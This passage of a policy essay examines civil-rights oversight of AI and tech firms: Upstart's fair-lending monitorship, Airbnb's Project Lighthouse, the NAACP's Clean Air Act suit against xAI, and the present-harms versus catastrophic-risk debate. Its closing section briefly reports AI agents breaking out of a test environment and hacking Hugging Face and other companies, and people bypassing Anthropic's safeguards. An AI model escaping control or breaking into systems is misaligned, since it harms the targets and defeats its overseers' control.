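Upstart and the monitor never agreed on how accurate a fairer model has to be. As an invented example, suppose the existing model has errors of 90, 95, 100, 105 and 110 on five batches of loans, and a fairer model's error is 3 points higher on each. Upstart would compare the models batch by batch and find that the fairer one is worse every time. The monitor would point out that the existing model's average error of 100 is uncertain by about 3.5 points, so Upstart is already willing to use a model whose error could well turn out to be 103 and has little reason to reject a fairer model for averaging 103.

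Upstart's method is better at detecting a difference between the models, because a batch that is hard to predict is hard for both. It is much worse at showing whether the difference matters. With enough data, it would reject a fairer model for being very slightly less accurate, and most fairer models are at least slightly less accurate on the measure the original was optimized for.

The monitor's method also has a problem, because its acceptable range shrinks as testers add more batches, even though the cost to lenders stays the same. Using 15 batches instead of five cut the range from about 10 points to about 5. Model 2 would still have passed, but only narrowly. The two sides' underlying disagreement was over how much accuracy a lender must give up to reduce a disparity, and neither courts nor regulators have set a number.

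Upstart refused the monitor's standard for accepting a fairer model but accepted nearly everything else the monitor recommended, according to Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024). It improved the disparity tests it runs before every update, adopted the 90 percent threshold and limited the use of variables that could reveal an applicant's age. The monitor warned that even elaborate testing risks becoming "window-dressing" if a company rarely or never adopts fairer models.

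The monitorship ended in March 2024 with that question unresolved. Upstart said that its approach could substantially reduce disparities, but the monitor had not verified this, and the public has no figures to check it against. The CFPB is also less likely to apply pressure than it was. The *Fair Lending Report of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau 2024* notes that the agency's fair-lending work has since "shifted significantly" to match the current administration's priorities.

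### Airbnb's Project Lighthouse

Murphy began working with Airbnb in 2016, after Black guests had complained publicly that hosts were turning them away. One guest had filed a class action, but a judge sent his case to private arbitration, which made it much less of a threat to the company. In 2020 Airbnb launched Project Lighthouse to measure this discrimination. It developed the project with the racial-justice organization Color of Change and consulted the NAACP, the Leadership Conference, Upturn and several privacy groups.

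Hosts who discriminate usually act on what they assume about a guest, so Airbnb measured perceived race, the race someone would infer from the guest's first name and profile photo. Because a list of millions of customers' perceived races would be dangerous if it leaked or employees misused it, Airbnb does not tie the data to individual accounts.

Removing names does not fully protect guests' privacy, because someone who knows that a guest has had exactly two requests accepted and one rejected might find the only row that matches. *Measuring discrepancies in Airbnb guest acceptance rates using anonymized demographic data* (Basu, Berman and colleagues, 2022) used a technique called p-sensitive k-anonymity to address this. At least k guests must share each combination of values that appears in the data, apart from perceived race. For example, three guests with two, three and five accepted requests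 might all appear with the average, 3.33. Each group must also include at least p different perceived races, because an intruder could still learn a guest's perceived race if everyone in the group had the same one.

This protection makes the measurement less precise. The total number of accepted requests stays the same, but if the guest with two acceptances was Black and the guest with five was white, averaging their counts hides the difference. Basu and colleagues work on Airbnb's anti-discrimination team, but outside experts, including staff from Upturn, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Harvard's Data Privacy Lab, reviewed their paper.

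The first results covered 2021 and used a random sample of 750,000 reservation requests, according to Fortune's *Airbnb discrimination study finds evidence of racial bias* (2022). The table compares them with the 2023 figures in Airbnb's *2024 Project Lighthouse Update* (2024). The last row is calculated from those figures.

| | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Successful bookings, guests perceived as Black | 91.4% | 94.8% |
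| Successful bookings, guests perceived as white | 94.1% | 96.2% |
| Gap | 2.7 points | 1.4 points |
| How much more often Black guests' bookings failed | 46% | 37% |

The gap in percentage points nearly halved, but the last row shows a smaller improvement. Bookings failed less often for everyone in 2023, which shrinks the gap in points even if Black guests' relative disadvantage stays the same. The four-fifths rule would not have flagged the disparity, since Black guests' success rate in 2021 was 97 percent of white guests'.

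Airbnb attributes the improvement partly to letting more guests use Instant Book, which doesn't require a host's approval, and partly to making unanswered requests more noticeable to hosts. Instant Book is a sensible remedy because it works even if hosts are as prejudiced as before. But Airbnb made 535 updates over three years and published no comparison group, so its figures cannot show how much any one change helped. The civil-rights groups could advise Airbnb but had no evident power to make it do anything. In September 2026, Airbnb's web page about the project, *2024 update*, still directed readers to the 2024 report.

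### Seats beside the chief executives

In April 2024 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) announced an AI Safety and Security Board to advise it on AI in critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems. Thirteen of its 22 members ran companies. They included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sundar Pichai of Google. Two members led civil-rights organizations: Maya Wiley of the Leadership Conference and Damon Hewitt of the Lawyers' Committee. The others were public officials, researchers and technology-policy experts.

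The board gave civil-rights leaders a regular way to meet the people who run frontier developers, and its subject included catastrophic risks. But it could only give advice and had no right to inspect a model.

In November 2024 the department published a framework it had developed with the board. The framework recommended that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and bias, and support independent assessments of models with heightened risks. It also called for civil society to help develop standards and do research on testing. The recommendations were voluntary, and the framework does not show which of them, if any, were included because of the civil-rights members.

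The framework had little time to influence anyone. On January 20, 2025, 67 days after it came out, President Trump revoked the executive order that had called for the board. The same day, the department's acting secretary ended all memberships on its advisory committees.

The Senate had offered civil-rights leaders an even weaker role in 2023. Between September and December, Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, and three colleagues held nine private "AI Insight Forums" with more than 150 guests. Wiley attended the first, along with Altman, Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and other executives. Critics said that companies dominated the forums and civil society was marginal. When the senators published a policy roadmap in May 2024, AI Now and other organizations responded with a "shadow report", calling for enforceable rules. Forum guests could influence senators but had no say in their decisions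 and no continuing role, which board members had until the government ended it.

### Which arrangements got results

| | Who appointed the reviewers | Data they saw | What they could compel | What changed | What lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook audit | Facebook | Policies and processes, with limited detail on AI | Nothing | New policies and a civil-rights executive | Advertising limits, but not supplier or leadership goals |
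| Upstart monitorship | Upstart and two advocacy groups | Data on applicants and the model | Adoption of recommendations, with no way to enforce it in court | Better testing before each update | Upstart's own tests, without a monitor |
| Project Lighthouse | Airbnb | Method and summary results | Nothing | Smaller booking gap | Public figures for 2021 and 2023 |
| DHS board | DHS | No right to company data | Nothing | A voluntary framework | No board after nine months |

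Data access mattered most for finding discrimination. The Upstart monitor and Airbnb's own team could measure what happened to real people, while Facebook's auditors mostly had to describe the company's efforts to measure it. Access did not guarantee agreement on what to do about the results. Upstart's monitor knew the model well enough to build an alternative, but Upstart rejected the monitor's standard for adopting one.

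It also helped that Upstart had agreed in writing to adopt the monitor's recommendations before it knew what they would be. It adopted nearly all of them. Of the four arrangements, this one came closest to tripartism, in which Ayres and Braithwaite wanted a group to have information, a seat in the discussions and the right to sue, all at once. The groups received confidential results through the monitor and had a seat in the discussions, but in exchange they had to give up their right to sue.

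The evidence on whether publishing findings helps is mixed. Facebook's auditors criticized its decisions on Trump's posts in a widely reported document, but Facebook didn't reverse the decisions. Airbnb's published figures were more useful because anyone could compare them from year to year. The Upstart reports explain the monitor's methods in detail but omit the approval ratios, so outsiders can't tell whether Black applicants are better off. An overseer of a frontier developer would do well to insist on publishing a few key results, even if it has to keep the rest confidential.

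Upstart made changes, and Facebook changed its advertising, after each faced a credible legal threat. Facebook is the stronger evidence that such threats matter, because it made some promises to settle lawsuits and others voluntarily over the same period. The advertising limits from the settlements stayed in place after January 2025, while the voluntary goals for suppliers and leadership did not. Airbnb is a partial counterexample because it reduced its booking gap while facing little legal risk.

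Financial interest may explain some of these results just as well. Airbnb earns money when more bookings succeed, and Murphy herself called its work against discrimination "good for business". Upstart accepted extra tests but balked at a standard that could have reduced its partners' profits. Facebook's advertising changes are harder to explain this way, because limiting advertisers' choices makes its product less attractive to them.

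Four cases are too few to prove which feature caused the results, and the features tended to occur together. Upstart probably opened its data and signed an agreement because it faced a possible lawsuit, so the effects of the data, the agreement and the threat are impossible to separate. All three companies had also agreed to some kind of review, and companies with worse problems may have refused. The cases are also not fully independent, because Murphy worked with both Airbnb and Facebook, and Relman Colfax worked on both the Facebook audit and the Upstart monitorship. The results may partly reflect the skill or caution of a few people.

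The Upstart monitor took 21 months from the signing of the contract to report a fairer version of a single lending model, and by then Upstart had moved on from that model. Delay and scope would probably be bigger problems at a frontier developer, which can release several models in that time, each of which does far more than predict loan repayments. A contract with a frontier developer would therefore need to give the reviewer access to each new model before its release.

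The other difficulty arises when the company refuses. Upstart's refusal freed the Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center to sue for discrimination, but they would have had to prove that a less discriminatory model could meet Upstart's business needs. The monitor itself accepted that a court might side with Upstart.

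## The NAACP's lawsuit against xAI as a test of enforcement power

The contract with Upstart left two advocacy groups free to sue if the company refused a recommendation. The NAACP has gone further by suing a frontier developer, xAI, over air pollution from the gas turbines that power a data center. The case is a citizen suit, in which a private party enforces a public statute. So far the NAACP has established that it may bring the case, despite objections from xAI and the federal government, but no court has decided whether xAI broke the law.

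### From the turbines to the October rulings

xAI runs its chatbot, Grok, from data centers in the Memphis area. According to the NAACP's *Complaint* (2026), xAI and its subsidiary MZX Tech installed 27 gas turbines between August and December 2025 in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line from Memphis, to power a data center called Colossus 2. The NAACP alleges that the companies had no air permit and that the turbines could emit more than 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, which form smog.

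Under the Clean Air Act, a company generally needs a permit before building a plant in this area that could emit 250 tons a year of such a pollutant. To get one, it has to show through modeling that the plant won't push pollution above federal limits and install the best available controls. The public can read the application and comment on it.

xAI had some reason to think it was exempt. In July 2025 Mississippi's environmental regulator told the company that the turbines were mobile, because they sat on trailers, and temporary, because each would stay for less than 12 months, as Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, reported. The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) took the opposite position on mobile turbines in January 2026, according to Akram-Boshar (2026), in *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit*. But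 it has brought no case against xAI.

On February 13 the NAACP and its Mississippi State Conference sent xAI, the state and the EPA notice that they intended to sue. Private plaintiffs then have to wait 60 days, which gives the company time to comply and the government time to act. The NAACP filed its complaint on April 14, the sixtieth day.

On May 6 the NAACP asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that would stop the unpermitted pollution while the case continued. By then xAI had added still more turbines, according to *NAACP Asks Court for Emergency Action to Stop Illegal Air Pollution*, a press release from Earthjustice, one of the two legal organizations representing the NAACP. The number of mobile turbines rose from 18 in the summer of 2025 to 57 by June 2026, according to court filings described in a Mississippi Today report that is cited in Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court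 Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026).

In June the Justice Department asked to join the case as a plaintiff and then dismiss it. It supported the request with a statement from Cameron Stanley, the Defense Department's chief digital and AI officer. He said that the military had used Grok in recent attacks on Iran and that hindering xAI would impair its work, according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026). xAI also moved to dismiss the case that month.

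The judge, Debra Brown, told the parties by telephone in August that she intended to refuse the government's request. The government appealed on September 18, before she issued a written order, and called her delay a "constructive denial". The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Mississippi, refused to pause the case. On October 19 Brown ruled that the government could join the lawsuit but not end it, and that its appeal was premature.

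Four days later the Justice Department filed a claim against the NAACP in the same case. It asked Brown to declare that the lawsuit "cannot proceed against the objection of the United States" (Moltzen, 2026, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*). On October 30 Brown denied xAI's motion to dismiss.

In late November, Earthjustice's page about the case, *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*, still listed the October 30 ruling as the latest update. So the injunction request and the appeal were apparently both still undecided, more than six months after the NAACP had asked for emergency help.

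Brown has ruled that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air-quality plan. She accepted that the state regulator had "fairly notified" xAI of its view but held that the regulator's view did not bind the court. The ruling removes much of xAI's defense, but it doesn't establish that xAI violated the Clean Air Act or that the turbines harmed anyone. xAI says the area meets federal air standards and that monitoring and expert modeling show the turbines have not caused violations.

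### How close a citizen suit comes to tripartism

Ayres and Braithwaite wanted a public-interest group to have the same standing as the regulator to sue, and the Clean Air Act comes close. After giving notice, "any person", including an organization, can ask a federal court to make a polluter comply and pay civil penalties. The main restriction is that the private suit can't go ahead if the EPA or the state has already sued the polluter and is diligently pursuing its case, which leaves an active regulator in charge of enforcement.

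The right to sue matters most when regulators do nothing. xAI had the state regulator's approval and the federal government's support, but winning over the regulator, in Ayres and Braithwaite's terms, was not enough, because the company still had to answer the NAACP in court.

That doesn't prove that xAI had captured its regulators. Mississippi officials may sincerely have read their own rules as exempting the turbines, and the Justice Department gave a reason for its position beyond xAI's profits. But that reason raises another concern, because the military is one of xAI's customers. Other frontier developers also sell to the government, and an agency that relies on a model has a motive to protect the company that makes it. An independent enforcer would therefore be more useful in this industry than in most, but would probably also meet more resistance from the government.

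The lawsuit doesn't give the NAACP the other two powers in tripartism, which are a general right to see the regulators' files and a right to join their discussions with xAI. The permit process would have given Southaven's residents a weak version of both, since they could have read xAI's application and objected before the company started the turbines. If xAI needed a permit, as the NAACP claims, then starting the turbines without one denied residents that chance.

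Fines alone are unlikely to change xAI's behavior. The NAACP is asking for penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation, so a violation lasting a year would cost at most about $45 million. SpaceX, which owns xAI, was worth more than $2 trillion in June, according to ABC News' *DOJ seeks to dismiss air pollution lawsuit against xAI data center*. Multiple violations would increase the total, but an injunction is the bigger threat. In a brief to the Fifth Circuit, xAI argued that if Brown granted one, Grok "would effectively cease to function" and the company would lose billions of dollars. Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, also warned that a shutdown would disrupt the state's economy.

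These predictions come from people who want the turbines to keep running, so they may be exaggerated. xAI also says that the turbines are temporary, that it has removed nearly a dozen and that a state order sets a retirement date for each of the others. If xAI retires them all before Brown rules, there will be little left for an injunction to stop, though the NAACP could still seek penalties for the time they ran.

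### Suing on behalf of members

A federal court will hear a case only if the plaintiff has standing. The plaintiff needs a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a court order could relieve. The NAACP doesn't breathe, so it relies on injuries to its members. The Supreme Court set out the rules for this in *Hunt v. Washington State Apple Advertising Commission* (1977). Under the Hunt test, an association can sue for its members if:

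- at least one of them could have sued alone;
- the interests it wants to protect fit its purpose;
- neither the claim nor the remedy requires individual members to take part in the lawsuit.

The complaint appears to have been written to meet this test. The NAACP says it has over 12,000 members in Mississippi, including more than 140 in DeSoto County, where the turbines are. It says it has another 2,500 across the state line in Shelby County, which includes Memphis.

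One injured member would be enough, and the complaint describes four without naming them. A nurse who rents a house less than a mile from the turbines wears earplugs at night because of the noise and worries that the pollution will give her asthma or lung disease. A couple who live about five and a half miles away use their gazebo less and invite relatives over less often. One of them has been hospitalized for breathing problems before, and they have discussed leaving the house, which has been in the family for more than 20 years. A retired man who lives about five miles away and spends most of his time working outdoors fears that the fumes will aggravate his existing health conditions.

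These details help establish the NAACP's standing to sue. In *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000), the Supreme Court accepted that people had standing because reasonable fears about a company's discharges had kept them away from a river, without requiring them to prove that the discharges had damaged it. The NAACP likewise doesn't need to show that the turbines have made anyone ill.

The other two conditions look easier to meet. The NAACP treats pollution in Black communities as a civil-rights issue and has a center for environmental and climate justice. It is also asking for remedies that don't depend on any one member's circumstances. If it wanted xAI to pay the nurse's medical bills, she would have to prove her losses from the turbines. An order requiring xAI to get a permit or install pollution controls needs no such evidence, and any penalties would go to the US Treasury.

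The NAACP may still have to prove these injuries. At this stage a judge generally assumes the factual claims in a complaint are true, and xAI can challenge them later.

The NAACP also doesn't need to represent everyone near the turbines to have standing to sue. It has shown that it has members nearby, but not that the tens of thousands of other people who live, work and study there want it to act for them. Some may prefer the jobs or tax revenue that the data center brings. The NAACP doesn't legally have to find out, which is reasonable when the aim is to make a company follow an existing rule, but would be less so if the NAACP were deciding what the rule should be.

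### The objections from xAI and the government

xAI argued that the NAACP could not sue on behalf of its members and could not prove direct personal injury. The Clean Air Act lets a person sue "on his own behalf", which is presumably where the argument about members came from. Brown ruled that the NAACP had "statutory standing", meaning that it was among the plaintiffs whom Congress had authorized to sue.

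The constitutional objection has much wider consequences. xAI and the Justice Department both argued that enforcing federal law is part of the executive power that Article II of the Constitution gives the president. Stanley Woodward, the department's third-ranking official, said ultimate responsibility for enforcement belonged to "the Executive Branch, not private interest groups", according to E&E News' *Trump DOJ wants to sideline citizens in pollution fights*. The best support for this view is that the penalties go only to the Treasury. A private group that asks a court to collect money for the government looks somewhat like a public prosecutor, but voters can't remove it and the president can't give it orders.

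Brown answered that citizen plaintiffs do not use the government's executive power, because they bring their own cases and the penalties remedy harm they have suffered (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit*, 2026). A penalty can help the nurse even if she never receives any of it, because it gives xAI a reason to stop. The False Claims Act, which covers fraud against the government, lets a private person sue in the government's name but expressly allows the government to dismiss the case over that person's objection. The Clean Air Act contains no such provision.

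The Justice Department tried to get the same result another way. The Clean Air Act lets the EPA administrator join a citizen suit "as a matter of right". According to *DOJ Argues for Executive Control Over Citizen Suits*, an analysis by the environmental law firm Beveridge & Diamond, the department argued that once the government had joined, it counted as an original plaintiff, and court rules let a plaintiff drop a case before the defendant has answered the complaint. In its first motion, the department had apparently overlooked that the right to join belongs to the administrator. *EPA joins DOJ's legal defense of Musk's xAI* (Kanu and Wittenberg, 2026) reported that the department added the administrator, Lee Zeldin, in July.

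Brown found no "fairly possible" reading of the law that would let the government dismiss the suit on its own, according to Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026). Congress had let regulators block a citizen suit only by bringing and diligently pursuing their own. That restriction would mean little if the government could join any suit it disliked and end it.

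In 1990 Congress rejected an amendment that would have let the EPA take over a citizen's claim for penalties and end it. This history favored the NAACP, but Brown was more cautious about it. Moltzen reported that Brown thought it showed, at most, that some members of Congress believed the EPA did not already have that power.

She also considered national security irrelevant to whether the government had the power to dismiss the suit. It will probably matter more in her decision on the injunction, since judges usually weigh the public interest and the harm to each side when deciding whether to grant one. The government's filing quotes Stanley as saying that Grok helped American forces deploy over 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets within 96 hours. A judge may well hesitate to cut off power to a system with that role, even if she thinks the NAACP will eventually win.

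Brown's reading of the statute looks strong, but her answer to the constitutional question is less secure, because she is one trial judge and higher courts may disagree. Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits* points out that nearly every major federal environmental law allows citizen suits. If the Supreme Court accepted the Article II argument, private groups could use those laws only when the president didn't object. The same would be true of any federal AI law with a similar citizen-suit provision. Private lawsuits would then do little to check a government that sides with the company, because the government could cancel them.

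### Members and specialist lawyers

The NAACP has its own legal staff, but two environmental law organizations, Earthjustice and the Southern Environmental Law Center, represent it in this case. Patrick Anderson of the Southern Environmental Law Center was the lead signatory of the February notice to Elon Musk. The lawyers had to work out how much the turbines could emit, which permit program applied and how federal rules fit into Mississippi's own plan. For example, they cited a federal emissions rule under which a turbine can count as stationary even when mounted on a vehicle.

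This arrangement is normal for the NAACP. Its *Advocacy & Litigation* page says it may work with other civil-rights groups, law firms and law schools to get the resources a case needs. Earthjustice represents its clients free of charge, so legal fees did not force the NAACP to choose between this case and its voting-rights work.

Earthjustice had the expertise to analyze a permit rule, but it needed a plaintiff who lived near the turbines or had members who did. The NAACP's members met that need. It has 112 local units in Mississippi, including college chapters and youth councils, and the nurse already volunteered with it in south Memphis, so the lawyers didn't have to build an organization after the turbines arrived.

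The Clean Air Act does not favor civil-rights organizations, however. An environmental group or neighborhood association with members in Southaven could have brought the same suit. The suit legally depended on having members in the affected area, which the NAACP's size and long history in the region made likely.

Research institutes such as AI Now and DAIR would find it much harder to bring a case like this in their own names, because they have no mass membership whose injuries could give them standing. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the Supreme Court held that an organization cannot create standing by spending money to oppose a defendant. An institute could still supply experts or represent someone who had been harmed.

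### An air permit says nothing about the model

The lawsuit is about how xAI powers its computers. If the NAACP won everything it has asked for, xAI would have to stop running the turbines until it had permits, install pollution controls, and pay penalties. It could then train any model it wanted. In March 2026 the state approved permits for permanent turbines at the same site, and xAI could train a dangerous model just as easily in a data center powered by those.

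An injunction would also be a poorly targeted way to control AI. It would affect a harmless model as much as a dangerous one, and it could affect other developers too. Bot Mutiny reported xAI's statement that the Southaven facilities support Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini as well as Grok. The Clean Air Act would not restrain a developer whose model could help someone build a weapon if the developer's electricity came from a permitted plant.

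The three state laws on frontier AI address catastrophic risks more directly, but they don't let private groups enforce them. Under California's SB 53, only the attorney general can sue a developer for civil penalties. Employees can sue over retaliation for reporting a danger, but outside groups can't sue to enforce the safety rules. New York's RAISE Act also relies on the attorney general and doesn't let private parties sue under it. Illinois's SB 315 appears to leave enforcement to the state too.

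| Law | Who can sue over a violation | Can a private group enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Clean Air Act | The government, or any person after notice | Yes, unless the government is already diligently pursuing its own case |
| California SB 53 | The attorney general | No |
| New York RAISE Act | The attorney general | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Apparently the attorney general | Apparently not |

If a developer in California ignored its own safety framework and the attorney general chose not to act, the NAACP could publish a complaint or lobby the legislature, but it couldn't sue, as it did in Southaven. It would be in much the same position as the researchers who found possible violations of New York City's hiring law but could not make the city pursue them.

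A state has decent reasons to leave enforcement to a public official. An attorney general answers to voters or to whoever made the appointment, can keep sensitive security information confidential and won't bring dozens of overlapping cases. Letting anyone sue could also attract competitors and lawyers looking for settlements. The Clean Air Act addresses some of these problems by requiring notice before a suit and letting the government take the lead, and a state could do the same. It could also allow only organizations it had approved in advance to sue, which would be closer to what Ayres and Braithwaite proposed.

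Standing is the harder problem. The nurse in Southaven can hear the turbines from her house, but a person who fears that a model will help someone release a virus faces the same risk as everybody else, and the harm may never happen. Federal courts usually turn away plaintiffs like that, even if a statute allows them to sue. State courts can set their own rules on standing, and Article II doesn't govern who may enforce a state's law. A citizen suit brought in state court under a state AI law could therefore avoid both main obstacles, although Congress might still override the law.

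Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act already works somewhat like this for another technology, letting people sue companies that collect their faceprints without consent. The ACLU and several community organizations used it to sue the face recognition company Clearview AI, which agreed in 2022 to stop offering its faceprint database to most private companies nationwide. The Southaven lawsuit can't restrict what xAI sells in this way, because it can only change how the company gets its electricity.

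A private right to sue would work best for duties that a court can check easily. A group could prove that a developer had published no safety framework, or had missed the 15-day deadline for reporting a known incident, about as easily as the NAACP can prove that xAI had no permit. Proving that a developer had tested its model badly would be much harder, because the group would need the test records and someone who could judge the tests.

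## What these organizations have said and done about catastrophic risks

A right to sue over a developer's safety tests is useful only to an organization that cares about the dangers those tests are meant to detect. Civil-rights and algorithmic-justice organizations have written a great deal about AI, but little of it concerns engineered viruses or models that escape human control. Work on present harms, such as those from hiring tools and wrongful arrests, may have crowded out work on catastrophic risks. To establish this, one would have to show that the organizations would do more about catastrophic risks if they did less about present harms, which is harder than showing that they lack interest.

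### Two letters to Congress

On July 16, 2026, the Leadership Conference and 29 other organizations wrote to a House Democratic commission on AI. The signatories included the Lawyers' Committee, the National Urban League, Color of Change, Data & Society and several labor unions. They wrote about discrimination, privacy and lost jobs, and did not mention catastrophic risks.

Two months later Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), an AI policy advocacy group, published a letter to Senate leaders. Twenty organizations signed it, including the Future of Life Institute, Common Cause and Consumer Reports. They wrote that the most advanced AI systems present "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity", and cited that summer's incidents and warnings from whistleblowers.

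| | July 16 letter | September 16 letter |
|---|---|---|
| Organizations | 30 | 20 |
| Testing | Mandatory bias tests, including independent audits | Mandatory independent evaluation of advanced models |
| Rules | Liability for disparate impact, privacy protections | Binding safety standards set by the government |
| Workers | Money for training and reskilling | Nothing |
| State laws | No federal override | A federal minimum that states can exceed |

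Of the 47 organizations that signed at least one, only three signed both: Americans for Responsible Innovation, Demand Progress Action and Public Citizen. No major civil-rights organization signed the September letter, although its demands look quite similar to those in July. Both groups of signatories wanted outsiders to test AI systems and states to keep their own laws.

A missing signature is weak evidence that an organization is indifferent to a letter's subject, because the organization may never have seen the letter. The NAACP, the ACLU, AI Now and DAIR signed neither the July nor the September letter in their own names, but the NAACP's absence from the July list clearly does not mean that it is indifferent to discrimination. Each letter also had its own purpose. The September signatories said they were setting out a minimum for frontier risks and that other measures deserved attention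 too.

The July signatories have less of an excuse for the omission, since they listed safeguards that "any comprehensive AI legislation" should include, and such a law could reasonably cover a model that helps someone build a weapon. But they wrote before some of the events that alarmed the September signatories, which might explain the omission.

Other statements make that less likely. On August 5, after OpenAI had confirmed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, eight civil-rights organizations responded to a Senate committee's work on several technology bills. In the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Civil Rights Advocates on Senate Commerce Committee Markup* (2026), they said that "guardrails absent civil rights protections are not meaningful guardrails". Taken literally, that would make a law requiring tests for biological weapons meaningless unless it also dealt with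 bias. They were mainly discussing privacy and probably didn't have such a law in mind, but they said nothing about catastrophic risks.

In October 2023, 87 human-rights and civil-rights organizations wrote to Congress about the risks of AI, which they described as "not theoretical". They listed biased hiring software, wrongful arrests, fraud using fake audio and video, and the energy that large models consume. Human Rights Watch published the letter in *US: Congress must regulate artificial intelligence to protect rights* (2023).

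These documents show fairly consistent priorities over three years. Nothing in them suggests that the organizations once worked on catastrophic risks and then stopped, so they don't show that other work crowded out work on those risks. A group founded to fight discrimination may simply be doing its job when it focuses on discrimination. Some researchers at algorithmic-justice organizations, however, have argued that putting present harms first is the right choice.

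### The case for present harms first

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in developing models more powerful than GPT-4. The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper about large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who all objected to the letter.

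They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as labeling synthetic media, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. They argued in DAIR Institute's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* that the harms of AI "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". They wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labor practices. Mitchell said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

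Part of their argument is that talk of a superintelligent machine escaping control can make the machine seem responsible, even though a company chose to build it. If a landlord's software unfairly rejects a tenant, by contrast, she can identify a landlord, a vendor and perhaps a developer who made bad decisions.

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres went further in a 2024 paper, which the DAIR Institute introduces in *The TESCREAL Bundle*. "TESCREAL" stands for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres argue that these movements carry on discriminatory attitudes from twentieth-century eugenics and helped make artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do almost any intellectual task, a goal of the industry. They argue that companies then use the language of safety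 to evade accountability.

Their paper also contains an engineering argument that doesn't depend on this history. According to the abstract, reprinted by the Center for Genetics and Society, engineers can test a system built for a particular use, but can't properly test an undefined one like AGI for safety. An auditor of a lending model, for example, knows what the model is for and what counts as a mistake, but nobody can write a comparable test plan for a system meant to do everything.

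Other critics focus on who benefits from talk of catastrophe, which may make AI companies' products seem more powerful. Alex Hanna of DAIR and Bender wrote in Scientific American in 2023 that wrongful arrests, surveillance and deepfake pornography were the real threat, and that "end-of-days hype" surrounded many AI companies. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* calls the language models now sold to consumers "brilliant marketing", because AI companies present them as proof that much bigger advances are close. It also cites an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft that defined AGI as AI able to generate $100 billion in profits.

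AlgorithmWatch, a European research and advocacy organization, offers the most careful version of this position. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp say that they take long-term risks seriously. They mainly criticize longtermism, the idea that effects on the far future should dominate today's decisions.

They object to its arithmetic. As an invented example, suppose that 10,000 trillion people could live in the future if humanity survives. A policy that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a billion would then save ten million lives on average. By this calculation, the policy would outweigh any law about hiring software, yet nobody can measure so small a change in the chance of extinction. Such estimates come from experts' opinions about something that has never happened, so they can't be checked by repeated trials, as the odds of a coin toss can.

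Müller and Spielkamp also explain why companies might like this way of thinking. A company makes money if AI stays under control, and profits are irrelevant if everyone is dead, so worrying about extinction costs investors little in the meantime, while a discrimination law could be expensive next year. They also argue that longtermists neglect slower routes to disaster. For example, human rights violations could weaken democracy, which could leave governments unable to cooperate against some later threat.

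### The replies

Worrying about catastrophe doesn't depend on longtermism, because the people alive today are enough to justify the worry. A 1 percent chance of killing all of the roughly 8 billion people now living amounts to 80 million deaths on average. *Big bang, low bar*, published in 2024, responds to a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". It relies on the basic risk-management principle that the worse a failure would be, the more unlikely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Müller and Spielkamp are right that the 1 percent figure is only an opinion, but the belief that the figure is close to zero is also an opinion.

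In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) examined the causal steps behind the claim that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms. One version holds that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which then draws attention away from current harms. They think a simpler explanation for the investment is that people saw what ChatGPT could do, put money into the technology and then worried about where it was going. Even if the talk did increase investment, they argue, that wouldn't necessarily reduce attention to current harms. They concede that technology executives who resist regulation while promoting self-regulation could distract from those harms.

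Attention to one danger takes away from the other if both need the same money or time. Money donated to prevent extinction might otherwise have gone to malaria research. Time in Congress is much scarcer, because legislators pass few AI laws and one bill can easily displace another.

The critique of TESCREAL has a different weakness. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, the writer Ozy Brennan calls TESCREAL a loosely connected group of beliefs and questions whether the label is informative. More importantly, the history of an idea can't settle whether it is true. Whether a model can help someone make a virus doesn't depend on what its developers' intellectual ancestors believed. The engineering argument is better, but it gives more reason to worry about general-purpose models. If nobody can properly test such a system, that is a good reason to slow its release or not build it.

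#### What happened in 2026

The events of 2026 made it harder to call the danger imaginary. *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge* (Millar, 2026), an essay by an ethics professor, lists them. OpenAI's agents worked together over several months to break out of a secure test environment, then attacked Hugging Face, where Mitchell was chief ethics scientist when she criticized the 2023 letter. On September 10, Anthropic reported that people had bypassed its safeguards to carry out cyberattacks and mass surveillance and to try to develop weapons, including biological ones. On September 18, Google said that Gemini had broken into three companies' systems in May.

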